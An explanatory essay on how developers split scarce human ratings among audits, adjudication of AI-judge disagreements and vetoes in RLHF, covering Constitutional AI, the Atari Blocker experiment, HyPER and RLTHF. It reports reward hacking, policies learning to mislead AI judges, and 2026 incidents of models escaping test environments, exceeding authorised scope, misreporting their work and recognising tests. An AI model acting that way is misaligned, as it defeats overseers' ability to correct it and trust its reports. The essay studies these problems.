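# Dividing scarce human ratings among audits, vetoes and disagreements between AI judges

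## How human and AI ratings are combined in a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Its best-known use is in chatbots. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word over a very large body of text. At that point it may follow a question with stray text rather than an answer. RLHF later shifts the model towards the answers that people prefer. Since 2022 developers have handed more and more of the judging to other AI models, because people are slower and more expensive. They still use some human ratings, and have to decide whether these should go to spot checks on the AI judges, cases in which the judges disagree, or a power to stop the training altogether.

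### How a reward changes a model

Engineers call the model in training the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing outputs, giving each possible response to a prompt a probability. During training, the policy typically produces several responses to the same prompt. Each response receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes responses with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If four responses earn 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4, so the last becomes more likely, the first becomes less likely, and the middle two cause no adjustment. A judge that scores every response one point too high therefore does no harm, because the average also rises by one point, but a judge that gives an extra point only to confident-sounding answers will tend to produce a confident-sounding model.

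In classic RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model, a second model that developers build from human comparisons before the training run starts. Raters look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which yields a preference pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer.

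The reward model has to turn many such choices into scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, under which the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, a rater is predicted to prefer each with 50% probability. A one-point gap raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a two-point gap raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so a score of 7 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

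A reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons will score some responses wrongly, and a policy trained to maximise its reward drifts towards those errors. This leads to reward hacking, where the policy earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The common remedy is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. A larger τ keeps the policy closer to that starting model. The penalty can slow reward hacking, but it does not show when hacking has begun.

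### Where the AI judge came in

In this pipeline, people label pairs of responses before training, typically tens of thousands of them, and a model does the scoring during training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model for part of the labelling as well. They worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wanted an assistant that was both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers supplied 135,296 comparisons of which response was more helpful. For harmlessness, the researchers used no human labels. They wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution", and had a model apply them.

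The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers to prompts that invited harmful ones, following a principle drawn at random each time. The researchers trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers, and that model produced two responses to each of 182,831 such prompts. People had written 42,496 of these prompts and a model had written the rest. A separate language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, one principle and the two responses as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

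The training data included the probability that the feedback model gave to each letter, so a 60–40 judgement stayed 60–40. When the model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities jumped to nearly 0 or 100%, and the researchers got better results by restricting them to between 40 and 60%. This is a reason not to take an AI judge's stated confidence at face value.

A single preference model, also called a reward model, learned from both the human and the AI comparisons. About 57% of the comparisons came from the feedback model, an early and influential AI judge. An AI judge is a model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human rater.

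Crowdworkers then compared the finished models and found that, at a given level of helpfulness, the new ones were less harmful than models whose harmlessness labels came from people. The comparison was slightly uneven because Bai and colleagues had told these crowdworkers to prefer an answer that engages with the question over an equally harmless evasive one, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

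With too much training, the policy also began to add reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to most of the hostile prompts. People had to read the outputs to find this fault, because the reward was rising as it developed and so was unlikely to reveal it. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, a small early example of using human judgement to guide the AI judge rather than to label individual answers. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

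### AI judges in 2025 and 2026

AI feedback has since become a default method, according to Lambert (2026), who advises newcomers in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to try it before paying for human data. He estimates that a human preference label costs about $1, sometimes more than $10, and an AI label less than one cent. His AI price is for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a judge that reasons at length or searches the web costs much more.

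AI judges now score outputs during a training run as well as labelling pairs before it. From late 2024, developers increasingly gave them rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. If a user asks for five obscure museum artefacts, the first criterion might be that the answer contains exactly five. A judge checks the response against the list, and the result becomes the reward, even though there is no answer key. Often a model also writes the rubric. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model being trained generates the rubrics for its further training, so it produces both the answers and the criteria for grading them.

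Such judges are popular, but how well they hold up under training is not fully settled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a larger model whose ratings they treated as correct. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, the policy's reward kept rising while the larger model's ratings of it fell. Policies trained with judges that reasoned in writing first earned much better ratings from the larger model, but they did so by learning to write outputs that mislead several AI judges at once. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that operate graphical interfaces, lists the robustness of judges under sustained training as an open problem.

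AI developers still use human labels. Lambert cites work in which the best mixture was one where people labeled a set of difficult cases and AI labeled most of the rest, and he reports that companies often regard their human data as a major technical advantage. He also says that no study has examined the balance between human and AI labels across a broad range of tasks.

His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have the reverse. Noise is random error, as when two raters disagree or one rater answers differently on another day, and it tends to cancel out over many ratings. Bias is error in the same direction every time, so more labels from the same judge don't reduce it, and a policy can learn to exploit it. If the rule holds, a few human ratings are useful even alongside millions of AI ratings, because their errors are of a different kind. But the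 rule is a practitioner's generalisation, and human raters have biases too, as their preference for evasive answers showed.

### Ten million gradings

A single training run shows why human ratings are scarce. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemma, an open model from Google, to retract or correct its own false statements. Each step used 32,768 graded samples, so the first 300 steps needed 9,830,400 gradings. Grading a sample meant checking a factual claim and the attempt to fix it, and the team's best judge for this was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, with web search. At $35 per thousand searches, the searches alone would have cost $344,064. This is a deliberate underestimate, since it assumes one search per grading and leaves out the other charges for running Gemini and the extra samples that training generates and discards.

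The team avoided that cost by having Gemini label a smaller set of examples. They used those labels to train probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The probes supplied the factual part of the reward over the same 300 steps for about $3,818 in computing. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers had used a weak language model as a cheaper judge, but the policy ended up making more false statements than before.

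If people replaced the judge and needed one minute per grading, which is an assumption, the 300 steps would take 163,840 hours, or about 90 years of full-time work. Auditing 1% of the gradings would still take 1,638 hours, most of one person's working year. One minute is probably too low. When Prasad and colleagues checked their two labelling pipelines by hand, on a little over 500 random examples, each check involved new web searches and reading the claim in its context.

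At Lambert's lowest price of $1 a label, having humans grade every sample in the run would cost $9.8 million, and a 1% audit would cost about $98,000. AI labels for every sample, at one cent each, would cost about the same as that audit.

Throughput, the number of ratings a source can deliver in a given time, is a separate constraint that money only partly relieves. The probes needed 12.43 hours for the 300 steps, or about two and a half minutes a step. A 1% audit covers about 328 outputs per step, so roughly 130 people would have to work at the same time for the human scores to reach the policy before its next update. Slower judges give people more time to rate. In the experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues, the judges that reason in writing used as many machines as the policy, and a training step took about six minutes. Developers can also let the human scores arrive late, but those scores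 then correct a policy that has already changed.

The third quantity, noise, determines how many people must rate the same item before their verdict deserves more trust than the AI judge's, so it multiplies the other two.

All of this concerns accuracy, or how closely the reward tracks what its designers wanted it to measure. A standard is legitimate if the people it affects have reason to accept it. An accurate reward can lack legitimacy, for instance if those people had no say in the principles behind it.

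### Audit, adjudication and veto

In an audit, a person or a more reliable test rescores an output that a cheaper judge has already scored. Developers pick the output at random, regardless of whether anything looked wrong, or by some other rule. The new score replaces the old one and directly changes only that output's reward, so a random 1% audit leaves about 99% of the judge's mistakes uncorrected. Audits are more useful when developers also use the gaps between human and AI scores to estimate how wrong the judge is on the outputs nobody checked. Even then, rare faults are hard to find. If one output in 10,000 has a certain defect, the 98,304 audits in the example above would turn up about ten cases.

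In adjudication, a person settles a case when two AI judges disagree or one has low confidence. The verdict can then go into the judge's training data, which changes the rewards the judge later gives similar outputs. Prasad and colleagues propose a version without people, in which a verifier that uses more compute takes over whenever a probe is unsure. Detecting disagreement or low confidence takes little extra computation, because the judges reveal both in their ordinary ratings. But when all the judges confidently make the same mistake, the case does not go to a person. The policies that learned to mislead several judges produced outputs that caused such mistakes.

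A person initiates a veto after reviewing an output, an updated version of the model or a product ready for release, and blocks it regardless of the AI judges' scores. The broadest vetoes affect the whole training run: the developers discard an update, return to an earlier saved version (a checkpoint) or withhold the release. A veto doesn't change the judges unless somebody also turns the blocked cases into training data. It also requires a person to be watching at the right moment, which is easier to arrange for a release than for a process that scores some 220 outputs a second.

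## A human veto during training: the 2017 Atari experiment

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained AI systems to play old Atari video games while a person watched every move and vetoed any action that would lead to what the researchers called a catastrophe. The game's own points served as the reward, so there was no AI judge at the start. After about four hours, the researchers replaced the person with an AI judge, a classifier trained on that person's decisions.

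### How the veto worked

A policy that plays a game, usually called an agent, receives a picture of the screen, called a frame, and picks an action such as moving up. In this experiment, if the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one before it reached the game, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers slowed the games down so that a human could keep up.

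The researchers stored every frame with the proposed action and a yes-or-no label for whether the person had blocked it. After about four and a half hours, they paused the game and trained a classifier, the Blocker, to predict these labels. The Blocker then replaced the person and ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. It scored each action between 0 and 1 and blocked those above a threshold the researchers chose. A low threshold blocks many harmless actions and a high one lets catastrophes through, so their procedure was to start low and raise the threshold until the agent could learn the game.

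Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers made up a rule for each game. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a bird flees from a coyote, it must not lose a life on the first level. A person can prevent any of these violations at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong is harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

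Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which still means about 100 deaths in every million frames.

The researchers also tested whether the penalty alone could prevent catastrophes, without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty higher than any reward the agent could earn by breaking the rule. Catastrophes became rare but never stopped. In Pong the likely cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and 30%. When the researchers switched off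 further learning, attempts fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per game, and to zero when the agent also stopped choosing its actions at random. These were small networks, and the exact rates won't carry over to a language model. Still, the result is a reason to keep a veto in place after the policy seems to have learned from it.

### Where the Blocker failed

The Pong Blocker worked on several agents it had not been trained on, including one the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Road Runner was harder because the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second.

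An early version of the Blocker kept deaths low for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker missed these deaths because the top of the screen looked unlike the other positions it had learned from.

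In another case of reward hacking, the agent learned to exploit an error in the classifier without needing to know that there was a Blocker. Random exploration led it to a kind of death that the classifier failed to block, and the points it earned made it more likely to repeat that behaviour.

The researchers needed only 20 minutes to correct the wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 frames of training data, and then they retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which suggests that labelling mistakes had also contributed to the failure. But they knew something was wrong because the game counts deaths. A language model's training run has no such counter for the faults its judge misses, so people have to look for them.

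### Why rare catastrophes are expensive to teach

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the human time, C, that it takes to train a Blocker:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs for one frame, N is the number of example catastrophe attempts the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of frames the person watches for each attempt. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166, which gives about 4.4 hours of human time.

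The agent had only begun to learn during those hours and kept heading for the forbidden zone, so the person saw an attempt roughly every two minutes. Once it had learned to stay away, ρ rose to around 100,000, and a person would have to watch for 22 hours to see one attempt.

| Pong agent | Time per frame (t) | Frames per attempt (ρ) | Attempts needed (N) | Human time (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.8 s | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
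| Already avoids the zone | 0.8 s | 100,000 | 120 | 111 days |
| Already avoids the zone, fastest possible human | 0.1 s | 100,000 | 120 | 14 days |

The 111 days of around-the-clock watching equal about a year and a half of working hours. All of that time goes to teaching a classifier that a paddle should stay off the bottom of the screen.

The dominant term is ρ, so almost all of the person's time goes on frames where nothing is wrong. ρ grew about 600-fold between the beginner and the trained agent, while t can shrink only eightfold before it reaches a tenth of a second, which the researchers treat as the human limit. N can't be cut much either, because the Blocker needs a fair number of examples, and more when catastrophes come in many forms.

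Saunders and colleagues also considered a harder case, Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms in which the agent can walk off a ledge and die. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, which the researchers estimated would take a year or more of human time. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years without a break. More efficient agents would reach those rooms sooner, but they would also learn to avoid the ledges sooner, leaving fewer examples of falls. Similarly, the better a language model already behaves, the more a person has to read to find something worth blocking.

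The veto can make examples scarcer too. In Space Invaders the agent starts on the left, and after the person had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier. The researchers estimated that a person would have to label for 70 hours to collect examples from the other two barriers. They got around this by starting some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

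They suggest doing this more deliberately, with agents that seek out catastrophes early in training. They also suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches a situation it hasn't met before. The person would then watch much less, but the program that decides when to call must never overlook a new kind of catastrophe, so it needs the reliability that the Road Runner Blocker lacked.

Robotics researchers have continued this work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, ThriftyDAgger, that uses novelty and risk to decide when a person should take over a robot. It also presents an "intervention agent", a successor to the Blocker, which learns alongside the robot's policy and decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A human can still take over as a last safeguard.

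### What a veto conveys

A block marks an action as unacceptable, but it does not rank the acceptable ones. The person overseeing Pong never taught the agent how to win a point. The agent learned that from the score. For a language model, the ranking would have to come from AI judges or human comparisons.

Suppose a policy writes four responses, and its only reward is 1 for each response a person allows and 0 for each one the person blocks. If the person blocks one, the average reward is 0.75, so that response becomes less likely and the other three all become more likely by the same amount. If the person blocks none, all four rewards equal the average and the policy doesn't change, even if one response was excellent and another barely passable.

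Most decisions to allow something also carry very little information. A choice between two evenly matched responses carries one bit, as much as a fair coin toss. If the human blocks one frame in 166, each decision carries about 0.05 bits on average, and at one in 100,000 it carries about 0.0002 bits. An unblocked frame may not be safe, because it gets the same label whether the human approved it or wasn't paying attention.

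A human veto sets a minimum standard by marking an output as unacceptable. Preference comparisons don't record this. When both responses in a pair are unacceptable, the rater still picks one, so the reward model learns which is better but not that neither should have appeared.

People who oversee robots often convey more, because they take the controls and show what the robot should have done. These demonstrations help only if the person is good at the task. *UniIntervene++* mentions a method, RLIF, that avoids this requirement by treating the moment the person steps in as a negative reward, so the correction need not be close to the best possible one.

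### Vetoes over outputs, updates and releases

The Atari overseer vetoed individual outputs. Only this kind of veto can stop a harmful action before it happens, but a person, or a classifier that has learned to do the person's job, must judge every output.

A person can also veto an update to the model. The training run by Prasad and colleagues had only 300 updates, so one person could in principle approve each of them. But each decision would cover more than 30,000 outputs, and the person could read only a few. How many they should read depends on how rare a fault they need to rule out. Rejecting an update also doesn't show which outputs caused the problem. The developers can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but the fault may well return if they keep training with the same judge.

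OpenAI stopped whole training runs in 2026, after some of its models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

On 20 September an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, which is far too slow to block a single action. OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, as ANI reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security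 concerns*. During the pause the company used AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. The halt gave OpenAI time to make these repairs but did not itself correct the model.

A veto over a release takes the fewest decisions. In late September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission or misreported what it had done. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which Free Press Journal could not identify in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI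 Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 48%. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was less inclined to slacken when a task became difficult, but Mint describes a trade-off between that persistence and staying within bounds. Whoever holds a release veto has to weigh both qualities in a single yes-or-no decision, based on tests that sample only some of what the model will do.

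OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI published its safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, and the blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short, so some of the weakness behind the veto was also present in the next model OpenAI approved.

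GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better under test than in use, the people deciding on its release may see too little of the behaviour they would want to veto.

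## Choosing which comparisons humans label: HyPER and RLTHF

The person who oversaw Pong spent most of four hours watching harmless moves. Raters who compare responses also lose time, because on many pairs an AI judge would have picked the same response they did. Researchers have therefore tried to identify in advance which pairs people should label, so that a model can label the rest.

### Asking where the predictors disagree

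Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried an early form of this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing the agents the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward model trained on these choices scored all of the agent's behaviour, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of it.

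To choose the clips, the researchers trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons collected so far. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, used each model to predict which clip a person would prefer, and sent the contractors the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For example, if the three models put the chance that a person prefers the first clip at 10%, 50% and 90%, the variance is large, so a person sees the pair. If all three predictions are 50%, the variance is zero and nobody sees the pair, even though none of the models can predict which clip a person would prefer. Nobody sees it either if all three predictions are 95% and wrong.

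On some tasks, the agent did worse with this method than when the researchers picked pairs at random. They called variance a crude approximation of how much a person's answer would improve the reward model. The models may disagree about a pair because it is unusual, and the answer may then be of little use for judging ordinary play. A program with access to the true score supplied the labels in this comparison, so the result doesn't show how well people handle the pairs that such a rule selects.

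### HyPER: predicting the best mixture

HyPER, a system from Miranda, Wang and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), predicts how good a reward model would be if people labelled certain kinds of pairs and an AI judge labelled the rest, rather than measuring whether a model is unsure about a pair.

To learn this, HyPER needs pairs with both kinds of label, so the team built MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs labeled by paid crowdworkers and by GPT-4. They could then assemble many mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels, train a reward model on each, and record the model's score on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one response is known to be better.

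Miranda (2024) explained the next step in a blog post, *Hybrid preferences*. The team summarised each mixture as a set of counts, such as how many of the pairs sent to people had prompts of a certain length or two similar responses. A quadratic regression then learned to predict the RewardBench score from the counts. In its general form, such a regression is:

predicted score = a + Σ b_k n_k + Σ c_kl n_k n_l

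Here n_k is the number of human-labelled pairs with characteristic k, and the regression fits a, b and c. The second sum includes squares and products of the counts, so the benefit of human labels can level off. For example, the first thousand labels on complex prompts may help more than the next thousand. Evaluating the formula takes much less compute than training a reward model, so the team could simulate many mixtures and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

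Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures did 7–13% better on RewardBench than those trained on human or AI labels alone. On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels beat using only human labels. The method also worked on preference datasets that the regression was not trained on. In best-of-N tests, where a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one, the gain was 2–3%.

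Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity. Miranda suggests that simple examples may not need human labels, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the AI judge. If so, sending people the hardest cases would waste some of their time.

HyPER saves no labelling on its first dataset, because the team needed a human label for every pair in MultiPref before it could use the regression to choose pairs. At Lambert's lowest price of $1 a label, those labels would cost at least $10,000. HyPER reduces labelling only if developers can reuse the regression on new data.

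#### Does RewardBench favour AI labels?

RewardBench could favor reward models that agree with AI judges. People checked its pairs by hand, but models influenced which pairs went in. For one subset, *RewardBench* (2024) describes taking the preferred responses from a model with a 95% win rate on AlpacaEval and the rejected ones from a model with a 50% win rate. AlpacaEval gets its win rates from an AI judge, by default GPT-4, which also supplied the AI labels in MultiPref.

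This probably explains only a small part of the gain. The pairs in question belong to the chat category, which has 358 of the benchmark's 2,985 pairs by the count in *BiasScope* (2026). The mixtures also beat GPT-4's labels alone, so agreement with GPT-4 can't fully explain their success.

A bigger concern is that the team used RewardBench both to train the regression and to report the main result. Choosing the mixture with the best predicted score on a test tends to produce a good score on that test, so the 2–3% gain on other benchmarks is a safer guide to what a developer could expect, although it measures something different from the RewardBench percentage.

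### RLTHF: looking for the AI judge's mistakes

In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) try to find the pairs that an AI judge, GPT-4o, has labelled wrongly. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and they then train a reward model on those labels.

For each pair, the researchers subtract the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o rejected from its score for the one GPT-4o chose. If the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one −1, the gap is 4, and the reward model's ranking matches GPT-4o's label. If they score 0 and 2, the gap is −2, and the ranking contradicts a label the reward model was trained on. This usually happens because that label conflicts with a pattern in many others.

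The next steps are:

1. Sort the pairs by gap, from largest to smallest. The sorted gaps form a falling curve with two bends, which the researchers call the elbow and the knee. Labels before the elbow are mostly right, and those after the knee are the most doubtful.
2. Reverse the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone. The cut-off mirrors the elbow, so if the elbow is at a gap of 3, the cut-off is −3.
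3. Have people label pairs, starting from that cut-off.
4. Train a new reward model on the human labels, each counted several times, and on the AI labels that look reliable. Leave out many of the doubtful AI labels at first, and let more of them back in later.
5. Sort the pairs again with the new reward model and repeat.

Xu and colleagues ran this on a random quarter of each dataset. In each round, people labelled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. The researchers then used the last reward model to relabel everything and trained a policy on the result with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts the policy directly, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

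The RLTHF paper tests its method on HH-RLHF, about 161,000 pairs of chatbot replies that Anthropic collected, and on TL;DR, about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Humans labeled 6% of the pairs in the first and 7% in the second, or roughly 9,700 and 6,500 pairs.

| Result | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, GPT-4o labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Reward model accuracy after RLTHF | 89.6% | 88.0% |
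| Policy win rate, GPT-4o labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Policy win rate, random pairs to humans | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Policy win rate, RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Policy win rate, all "human" labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Accuracy here is the share of test pairs on which the reward model's ranking matches the "human" label. The win rate is how often another AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the trained policy's response over one from the same model before DPO.

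Choosing the right pairs did little by itself. In a separate test with a cheaper AI judge, GPT-4o mini, five rounds of human labels on HH-RLHF raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8% when the researchers didn't give those labels extra weight or leave out doubtful AI labels. With both steps, accuracy reached 87.7%. The random baseline apparently used neither step, since Xu and colleagues describe it as a plain mixture of human and AI labels. They report that RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random selection on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR, but some of that advantage must come from the weighting and filtering rather than the choice of pairs.

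RLTHF is good at finding labels that break the AI judge's usual pattern, but it can miss mistakes that the judge makes consistently. If GPT-4o always favoured confident-sounding answers, the reward model would learn the same preference. GPT-4o's wrong labels would then have large positive gaps and count as reliable, and step 2 could reverse some correct labels that conflicted with them.

The researchers do have people check a sample of the reliable-looking pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, which is at most about 40 pairs for a quarter of HH-RLHF. If GPT-4o were wrong on one in 20 of these, people would find about two errors, which would hardly look alarming. Measuring this kind of bias takes a larger random sample.

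### Who supplied the "human" labels

RLTHF's main experiments collected no new human ratings. When the method required a human label, the researchers looked up the existing one in the public dataset, but they had already changed many of those labels. They had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the altered labels as ground truth in all the experiments, including for the "human" row of the table.

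Xu and colleagues made these changes because both datasets contain many human errors, which tend to turn up among the difficult pairs that RLTHF sends to people. But a developer using the method would face the same problem, because its raters would spend their time on the pairs they are most likely to get wrong. The changes also made the labels more consistent with what a reward model can learn, which probably helped RLTHF's reward model reach almost 90%.

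As evidence that the altered labels are better, RLTHF reports that they raised the policy's win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged those contests, so the gains show that an AI judge preferred the results but don't show that the new labels are closer to what people want. The 6–7% figure is best taken as the share needed when the corrections are unusually consistent. With ordinary raters, developers might need several people per pair.

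Real people supplied HyPER's human labels. Using 37% of them worked better than using all of them, which fits Lambert's rule that human labels are noisy. With more careful raters, the best share to use might have been higher.

### When the policy changes

Both methods choose from a fixed collection of pairs. In reinforcement learning the policy's responses keep changing, so a selection rule that worked on earlier responses may stop working. For example, HyPER's regression could give misleading results if the responses became more alike, because similarity is one of the characteristics it counts.

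Labels collected only at the start of training may not cover what the agent does later. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the rallies repeated endlessly. In their main experiments, they collected labels throughout training, at a declining rate.

Neither HyPER nor RLTHF has had a comparable test. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that HyPER's experiments covered reward models and best-of-N selection, and left open whether the benefit carries over to a trained policy. For RLTHF, Xu and colleagues trained a policy, but only on the original pairs.

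*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of selecting pairs to label while the policy is changing. It used online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new responses and a judge labels pairs of them. One version picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in the rewards implied by the policy's own probabilities. The other picked pairs at random. The selective version had no consistent advantage in win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

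Selecting pairs did prevent some failures in Gemma-2B, the weakest model in the harmlessness tests. Some runs with random pairs badly damaged the model's general abilities. With two of the judges, its average benchmark score fell by about 10 to 12 points when the pairs were random but hardly changed when they were selected.

Oh and colleagues used models with at most 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and AI judges in place of people. The same judge labelled every training pair, so there was no cheaper labeller whose mistakes a person could correct. The result is evidence against choosing pairs by the policy's uncertainty, but it does not test RLTHF's approach of looking for wrong labels.

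### A successor that looks for confident mistakes

Ding and colleagues also look for wrong labels, and they compared their method with random selection. Their AI judge is a small model that predicts the preferences of particular people from written profiles. Three larger models make the same predictions, and the method estimates the small model's error on each pair as:

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

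Here p is the small model's probability that the person prefers the first response, and μ is the larger models' average. A pair with p and μ both at 0.5 has an s of 0.25. A pair with p at 0.9 and μ at 0.2 has an s of 0.65, so a person labels it first. A rule based only on the small model's uncertainty would choose the 0.5 pair and miss the small model's confident mistake on the other.

The researchers replaced 20% of the small model's labels with true ones and scored how close the whole set came to the true labels. On the profiles from Africa, the score was 81.9 out of 100 with no labels replaced and 85.5 when the researchers chose which pairs to relabel at random. Choosing pairs on which the small model was unsure gave 86.8, choosing those on which the larger models disagreed gave 87.4, and the new method gave 90.4.

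The advantage carried over to policies trained with DPO. Replacing every AI label with a true one improved the policy's predictions of what people prefer, and the new method achieved 75–86% of that improvement with a fifth of the true labels. Selecting comparisons by the small model's uncertainty achieved 40–49%. In absolute terms, the new method led the next-best method by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

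The true labels again came from existing datasets, and the policy experiments used synthetic people. The method also requires larger models that can expose the judge's mistakes, which a developer lacks if its judge is already its best model. A developer that does have better models could use them for the labelling instead.

Other recent methods use human labels to improve the AI labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) retrieves similar human-labelled pairs and shows them to the AI judges as examples. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a few trusted labels to estimate how likely each of the other labels is to be wrong.

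Ding and colleagues also ask whose preferences the human labels record, a question that HyPER and RLTHF leave out. Their method lets a developer give some people more weight. When they doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the profiles, that tenth received more than a third of the true labels. The combined set of true and AI labels then matched that tenth's preferences more closely, but the average match across all the profiles fell.

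## Sending AI-judge disagreements to humans: what panels of judges miss

HyPER and RLTHF need a labelled dataset or several rounds of training before they can choose which pairs to send to people. Adjudication is simpler because it sends a pair to people when a single judge has low confidence or a panel splits, and both signals come with the judges' ordinary verdicts. How much it misses depends on how often a single judge is confidently wrong or a whole panel agrees on the wrong verdict.

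### Setting a confidence threshold

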